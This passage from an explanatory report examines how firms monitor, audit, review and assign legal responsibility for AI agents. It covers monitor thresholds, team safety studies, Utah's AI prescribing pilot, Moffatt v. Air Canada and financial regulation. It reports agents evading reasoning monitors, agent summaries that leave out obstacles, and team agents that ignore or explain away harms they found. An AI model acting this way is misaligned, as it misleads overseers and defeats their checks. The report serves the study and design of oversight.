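If the company uses a risk score, it has to choose how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Suppose the agent gets 50 of its 5,000 cases wrong.

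| Threshold | Errors flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 990 | 5% | 104 |
| Medium | 45 | 248 | 15% | 29 |
| High | 30 | 50 | 38% | 8 |

The low threshold misses only two errors, but it produces more work than eight reviewers can do. Even at the medium threshold, where the monitor flags 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good cases, most alarms are false because good cases far outnumber bad ones. If the agent improved and made only five errors a day, fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real, and reviewers would soon expect every alarm to be false.

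Errors the monitor misses also add to those the reviewers miss. If the monitor flags 45 of 50 errors and reviewers recognise 70% of those, together they stop about 32, or 63% of the total. A better monitor could send reviewers at most five more errors, while they already miss 13 or 14 of the 45 it flags.

A live monitor must also decide whether to interrupt the agent. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors on simulated back-office work. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor sees the task, the available tools and everything the agent has done so far. It can let the action proceed or replace it with another, but it may intervene only once per run. The test penalizes the supervisor both for letting the agent make a mistake and for interrupting an agent that would have succeeded. A company should score its own monitor the same way, because if it counts only missed errors, a monitor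 that stops every action will get a perfect score.

OpenAI runs a monitor that reads the reasoning its agent GPT-6 Astra writes while working and looks for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, according to Transformer, an AI news site. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss such behaviour, or intervene only after the harm is done. In some tests, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the company's safety documentation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A monitor should therefore check the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

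A monitor can miss the same problems as the agent it checks. If a forged receipt fools the agent, it will probably also fool a monitor that runs on the same model and sees the same receipt. A simple rule that checks the shop's own records for the payment could expose the forgery.

### Why agents check less in a team

Companies also build teams of agents that share a job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that such teams often acted less safely than one agent working alone, so companies may not be able to rely on the agents to catch each other's mistakes.

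In one task, an agent or a team built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least:

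(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between them. The team had a manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing a single agent therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave, even if both use the same model.

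The researchers had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it. Each agent stuck to its own part, which is reasonable for a programmer with clear instructions, but none took responsibility for the whole program.

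Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't assign those behaviours at random. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

| Change to the sepsis team | Effect |
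|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work, or the manager reviews it | Didn't reliably help, even with instructions to focus on safety |
| Every agent is responsible for the safety of the whole | Didn't reliably help |
| Agents report concerns to the manager, which decides | Didn't reliably help |
| Group chat | Helped somewhat with two models |
| The manager writes down the safety requirements first | Gained about 15 points, unevenly across models |
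| One agent is responsible for safety and may change any part | Gained about 26 points, unevenly across models |
| Written requirements and a safety lead together | Gained about 32 points and worked most reliably |

The safety lead worked partly because it tested the whole program and had the authority to fix the problems it found. The written requirements didn't lead to more testing, but they seem to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program. In a separate test on consulting proposals, teams also became more ethical with an independent ethics lead, at least with the older Claude Opus 4.1, which had clear room to improve.

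Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks that forced a choice between safety and business goals, so the gains could differ for other models and tasks. The lesson still plausibly applies to a bank. If one agent collects share registers, another screens names and a third writes the file, the omission of Larch Holdings' owners can go undetected even when each agent does its part correctly. The bank could make one agent responsible for the complete file, let it reopen any step, and test all the agents together.

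### What a log must contain

An agent's summary of its own work may leave out what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other tests of this kind, so the weakness is specific, but it affects the summaries that reviewers rely on. An agent that couldn't open one of five bank statements might report that it had reconciled the accounts.

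Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors. The reviewer needs a log that ordinary software writes as the agent works and that the agent can't edit.

| The log should record | So that an investigator can tell |
|---|---|
| The time, and the versions of the model, instructions and policy | Whether a recent change caused the error |
| Every message and document the agent read, as it was at the time | What information the agent had when it acted |
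| Every tool call with its result, including failed ones | What the agent did, and what stopped it |
| The agent's final report | Where its account differs from its actions |
| Every monitor's score and alarm | Whether the monitor missed the error or a person dismissed it |
| Who approved the action, when, and what their screen showed | Whether the reviewer could have noticed |
| Later complaints, corrections and repeat contacts | What harm followed |

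Suppose a customer complains that the shop refused a valid refund three weeks ago. If the log contains only a link to the policy, the investigator will open today's version and may conclude that the agent made a mistake. A saved copy might show that the policy excluded the item that day. The shop would then have to look for other customers it refused under that version, which it can do only if the log records the policy version for every case. These logs hold a lot of personal information, so the shop should also limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

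### What an audit sample can prove

Alarms and complaints reveal only some of an agent's errors. To estimate the total, a company needs people to audit a random sample of finished cases, including those that no monitor flagged and no customer complained about.

Suppose the auditors check 300 cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = about 5%

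The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* cases without an error, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. If the auditors find one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

A rate just below 1% may still be too high. At 5,000 cases a day, it would mean almost 50 errors a day, or about 18,000 a year. That might be acceptable if each error costs the shop a few pounds, but not if each one reveals a customer's address to a stranger. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the auditors would have to check 3,000 cases without finding an error, which would take 300 hours at six minutes each.

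The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they catch only 70%, a sample of 300 with no detected errors puts the true error rate below about 1.4%. An auditor who sees the agent's decision first is as open to automation bias as any other reviewer, so it is worth having auditors decide at least some cases before they see what the agent did.

A random sample can also miss errors in rare kinds of request. If 2% of requests concern bereavement, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. The agent could get half of these requests wrong and add only one percentage point to the company's overall error rate. The company should therefore draw separate samples for rare or sensitive requests.

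### Utah's staged release

A company can begin with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah is testing this approach with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. In a one-year pilot that began on 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's app can issue first prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Patients scan their face and enter their medical history, and the app chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

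A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the app issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) and the radio station KDXU (*Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*) report weekly checks, while HealthDay reports monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions.

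The first 100 cases are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. The table shows, for each group, the chance that at least one patient suffers a given harm.

| True frequency of the harm | Among 100 patients | Among 500 patients | Patients needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | About 30,000 |

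Even if none of the 500 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. Later checks of a 10% sample would also have a 90% chance of missing an isolated dangerous prescription.

Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If none of them had contained a serious error, the rate of serious errors would be below about 0.03%, but only for patients who resemble the test cases. A test on past cases also can't show how a new patient's skin will react to a cream.

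The pilot's other safeguards therefore have to provide most of the protection against rare harms. The app can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it excludes patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system. The company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, and it must also report how often physicians agree with the AI, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Patients also have weekly check-ins, which could reveal a bad reaction that a physician reading the prescription couldn't have foreseen.

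Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that acne creams carry little risk because their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI tools can meet the standards for practising medicine on their own. Wenus has the stronger case for these eight treatments, but his argument wouldn't apply to drugs whose rare side effects can kill. The more serious risk may be that the app mistakes another skin disease for acne and delays the right treatment.

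The number of patients is also a weak reason to move to the next stage. If physicians had rejected 20 of the first 100 prescriptions, reaching 100 patients would not justify ending advance checks. A staged release should set the error rate that allows the next step and the events that trigger a return to full review, including any change of model. Utah requires two other health pilots, run by August AI and Expect Fitness, to get written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight.

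## Who is responsible, and what regulators and courts require

When a mistake gets past an agent's limits, reviewers and monitors, someone has to bear the loss. The customer usually wants the company to pay, but the company may prefer to blame the software, its developer or the employee who clicked "approve". The best-known ruling on who is responsible comes from a dispute over two plane tickets.

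### Air Canada and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page that said the airline did not give this discount after the trip.

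Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. Moffatt bought tickets for $794.98 and $845.38 and applied for the discount within a week. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won. The decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), rests on negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that the company was careless in making it, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

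Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. In the words of tribunal member Christopher Rivers, this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, because companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers at work.

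Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct page didn't help the airline, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (Two slips in the tribunal's addition cost Moffatt $20. The differences in fares and taxes come to $670.88.)

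The decision has little formal authority. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners, and Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions alone. The legal scholar Steve Hedley called the analysis rather superficial in the email thread *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024). Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

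The tribunal's reasoning is still convincing for a wrong answer on a company's own website, but it leaves many questions unanswered. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without submitting them, so the tribunal never decided whether a company can use such terms to exclude liability for its chatbot. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked. Negligence depends on reasonable care, so a company that had tested its agent on thousands of cases and regularly audited samples might have a better defence, with its test results and logs as evidence.

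The case was also only about information. An agent that pays, cancels or trades raises other questions, such as whether a customer can keep a refund that the agent promised by mistake.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

Financial regulators want firms to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. The FSB's guidance has 12 practices that cover everything from the board's strategy to contracts with AI developers. For the bank agent that checked who owned Northgate Foods, they might mean the following:

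| Practice | What the bank might do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategy | The board decides whether agents should check clients at all |
| 2. Accountability | The bank names the people who answer for the agent |
| 3. Risk framework and documentation | It records the agent and its purpose in a central list |
| 4. Adaptability | It trains staff and learns from the agent's mistakes |
| 5. Risk assessment | It rates client checks as high-risk and repeats the assessment after launch |
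| 6. Selection | It chooses a model that suits the task and the risk |
| 7. Data | It makes sure the company registers are complete and current |
| 8. Explainability | It adds other controls if nobody can explain the agent's risk ratings |
| 9. Performance | It tests the agent before launch and monitors it afterwards |
| 10. Human oversight | It gives an employee the means to reject a file |
| 11. Cyber security | It rehearses an attack through text hidden in a client's documents |
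| 12. Outside providers | It plans how to check clients if the model becomes unavailable |

The FSB's draft doesn't bind banks. The FSB calls it a menu of practices, not an international standard, and warns that following it doesn't excuse a firm from local law. But the law firm Skadden says in its guide, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), that the practices are likely to influence national supervisors. A bank that ignores them may therefore have to explain why.

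The draft distinguishes nominal human review from meaningful review, which requires people with enough ability, authority and incentive to step in. It advises firms to reward careful decisions and to have people who didn't build the system monitor it. It also counts a customer's right to appeal as a form of oversight. Appeals are useful because a rejected applicant may know about a mistake that no employee could see in the file.

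The draft also tells firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything. But if the agent is rarely wrong, careful reviewers will approve almost everything too, so the firm would need to plant errors to tell them from careless ones.

### What changed between June and October

The FSB published the final text on 15 October 2026. CNA reports that the FSB had strengthened the advice on agents because of comments on the draft, growing interest among financial firms and the distinct risks of agents.

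| Subject | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Define which actions an agent may not take, and which need approval | Set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
| Higher-risk uses | Match oversight to the risk | More intensive human oversight is critical |
| Agents as staff | Adapt personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that agents don't reason like people and may misread their goals |

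The new advice on triggers is a smaller change than it seems. The draft already suggested human approval for risky steps, and one or even two approvals for payments above a certain value. The final text is more forceful but still lets each firm choose its triggers. A bank could set the payment threshold so high that its agent almost never needed approval. A supervisor should therefore ask how the bank chose the threshold, including how it considered the error rate and the possible loss.

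Dropping "synthetic employees" matters more, because a good record is a weaker reason to trust an agent than to trust an employee. The final report warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). If the bank gives its onboarding agent a tool for opening accounts, the bank should assess the agent again, even if the agent has read share registers well. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek summary of the final text, adds that how closely people oversee a system should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable it is.

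### What the industry objected to

The FSB (2026) published more than 120 responses to its draft, mostly from financial firms, trade associations and technology companies. Only a few came from public-interest groups such as Finance Watch and Better Markets.

GFMA (2026), a detailed submission from an association of large financial firms, asks the Financial Stability Board (FSB) not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. It argues that for low-risk internal uses, automated alerts and independent tests may work better than a manual step that adds nothing. That is right for many small actions, such as a $40 refund.

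GFMA also wants each firm to decide which uses are important enough for stricter controls. This is harder to accept, because a firm saves money whenever it rates a use as low-risk. The firm knows its own business best, but a supervisor should be able to see the error rates behind the rating.

GFMA's best argument is that regulators should judge oversight by whether it works, not by whether a review step exists. Banks might find that standard demanding, because showing regulators an "approve" button would no longer be enough and they would have to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. GFMA also argues that approval before launch isn't enough, because an agent's effective capabilities can change later, and asks for more attention to monitoring running agents. It also opposed the phrase "synthetic employees".

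AI Standards Lab, another respondent, points out that human oversight depends on continuing to have people who can do it. If analysts spend five years only approving files that an agent prepares, the bank may have nobody left who can trace ownership through three holding companies. That loss of skill would also undermine the bank's plan to do the work by hand if the agent fails. A bank could reduce this risk by having analysts complete some files without the agent.

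### Which rules bind firms

In the United States, FINRA first covered the risks of agents in its oversight report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* lists the risks that agents act without human approval, exceed their authority, mishandle sensitive data or are hard to audit. According to FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, agents also lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. For example, a broker's employee may know that an elderly client has never wanted to trade options, but an agent won't have that information unless someone recorded it.

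FINRA's 2026 oversight report creates no new rules, although FINRA's 2026 examinations will look at how firms manage these risks, according to GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*. FINRA's existing rules bind brokers, and FINRA intends them to apply whatever technology a broker uses, as Greenberg Traurig's *Providing Useful Tools FINRA Releases Its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains. FINRA's supervision rule requires brokers to assign each type of business to a qualified supervisor and to have reasonable written procedures. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, concludes that brokers that use generative AI need some human oversight, adapted quality-control testing, or both, which is much less than requiring a person to approve every trade.

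American banks have less specific guidance. Their federal regulators publish advice on model risk, which covers how banks should test and control the models they use for decisions such as lending, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that uses agents must still operate safely and comply with the rules on lending and money laundering. GFMA notes that most large language models in finance come from a few developers that don't share their training data or test methods. A bank therefore can't examine them as it would its own credit model, which is a practical reason to treat agents separately. Until the regulators issue guidance that covers agents, each bank has to work out for itself what adequate control of them means.

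Britain's Financial Conduct Authority applies its existing rules to AI agents. Under those rules, the senior manager in charge of an area can face penalties for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. In January 2026 the authority launched the Mills Review, which looks at how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The review can recommend new rules, but it doesn't impose any duties itself.

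The EU AI Act has the most explicit rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

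These duties cover only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. In finance, the main ones are assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. Agents that refund a purchase, check a company's owners, rebalance a portfolio or write a market report normally fall outside the list. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Under a separate duty that does cover support agents, developers must design chatbots so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

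| Source | Named person | Able to understand the system | Power to stop it | Approval before each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB practices (not binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only where the firm's triggers require it |
| FINRA's rules for brokers | A qualified supervisor | Part of reasonable supervision | Part of reasonable supervision | No general requirement |
| FCA rules | A senior manager | Part of taking reasonable steps | Part of taking reasonable steps | No general requirement |
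| US guidance on model risk | Doesn't cover agents | Doesn't cover agents | Doesn't cover agents | Doesn't cover agents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, except that two people must confirm some biometric identifications |

A company can therefore satisfy most of these rules with a person on the loop, and approval gates are mainly the company's choice. Separate consumer laws give customers the right to reach a person in customer service.

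### Would a nominal reviewer be enough?

Suppose a European lender's agent recommends accepting or refusing each of 240 loan applications a day, and an employee called Leila has to confirm each recommendation. In an eight-hour day, she has two minutes per application. Her screen shows a score and the recommendation, but not the applicant's documents, and she needs her manager's permission to overrule the agent.

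Leila is in the loop, but her review would fail the FSB's test for meaningful oversight. She can't judge the applications without the documents, has no authority to reject a recommendation, and falls behind if she tries.

Once the high-risk duties apply, the lender would probably also be in breach of the EU AI Act, since Leila can neither interpret the score properly nor override it. If the lender gave her the documents and the power to overrule the score, but still only two minutes per case, a breach would be less clear, because neither article sets a minimum time. The lender could argue that it had appointed a trained person with full authority, but a regulator could reasonably reply that "support" must include enough time to use that authority.

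A broker or a British bank would gain little from a reviewer like Leila. FINRA would ask whether the broker's procedures were reasonable, and having a supervisor who can't read what they approve would do little to show that they were. At the British bank, the senior manager would have to explain why the bank thought two minutes was enough. Leila's approval might even hurt the company in a case like Moffatt's, because it would show that an employee had the chance to correct the answer before the customer relied on it.

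### Dividing responsibility

At least four parties can contribute to an agent's mistake, and each controls something different.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, its updates and what it discloses about them | Known faults it concealed, and promises in its contract |
| Firm deploying the agent | The choice of model, the tools, the limits and the number of reviewers | Customers' losses from the agent's mistakes |
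| Reviewer | The decisions they have the time, information and authority to make | Approving a case unread when they could have read it |
| User | Their instructions and the information they supply | The result of a clear instruction that the agent carried out correctly |

It makes sense for customers to claim from the firm that deployed the agent. They have no contract with the model's developer and usually can't tell whether the model, a tool or an outdated policy caused the mistake. The firm can find out, and it decided how much the agent could do without approval. Similarly, the Australian government got its refund from Deloitte, not from the AI's developer. The FSB's draft describes banks that accept responsibility for the results of AI even when another company built it.

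The firm can then try to recover the money from the developer. The draft mentions warranties (promises about a product) and indemnities (promises to cover certain losses), but GFMA objects that banks may lack the bargaining power to obtain them. Suppose a model update makes an agent misread one type of share register, and the bank loses £500,000. If the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of £60,000, the bank bears the other £440,000.

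GFMA is right that a bank can't control what happens inside someone else's model, and its request that developers promptly disclose important changes is reasonable. But this lack of control is a weak argument for leaving customers with the loss, because the bank could have tested the update on old files with known owners before using it. If the developer doesn't allow such testing, the draft's advice is to limit the model to low-risk work or, if no other control is good enough, not to use it.

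It is harder to decide how much responsibility users should bear. Robinhood holds its customers responsible for every trade, which is fair if a customer asks for $200 of Ford stock and gets it. It is less fair if the agent buys the wrong fund, or chooses investments for a customer who couldn't have judged them. If the customer connects an agent from another company, the broker may not know what the customer asked for, and the agent's developer may not know what the broker's tools did. Finding out who made the mistake would then require both companies' logs.

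### When the reviewer only takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Leila's job fits the description. If the agent gets 5% of its 240 daily proposals wrong and she catches a quarter of the errors, she approves nine wrong decisions a day, or 1,980 over 220 working days. The lender's records would show that a person had confirmed each one, although the lender had made proper checking impossible.

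The usual defence of naming a reviewer is that people take more care when they have to answer for their decisions, which is plausible if they have time to read the file. But fear of dismissal can't make Leila read faster, and she might protect herself by asking her manager to refuse every doubtful application. Fewer bad loans would then have her name on them, but some people who should have got a loan would be refused. The threat of blame also does little to keep reviewers attentive when errors are rare.

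Reviewers should still bear some responsibility. A reviewer who has ten minutes per case and can see all the documents, but approves the case without reading them, has failed at the job. To distinguish that reviewer from Leila, an investigator needs to know how many cases were waiting, what the screen showed, and what happened to colleagues who rejected the agent's proposals.

If a proper check takes six minutes, Leila's 240 applications a day require 24 hours of work, which fills the eight-hour shifts of three reviewers. A lender that won't pay for three reviewers could have people check only the applications where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm. For the rest, its records should show that the agent decided alone, and the manager who chose that arrangement should be held responsible for the errors.
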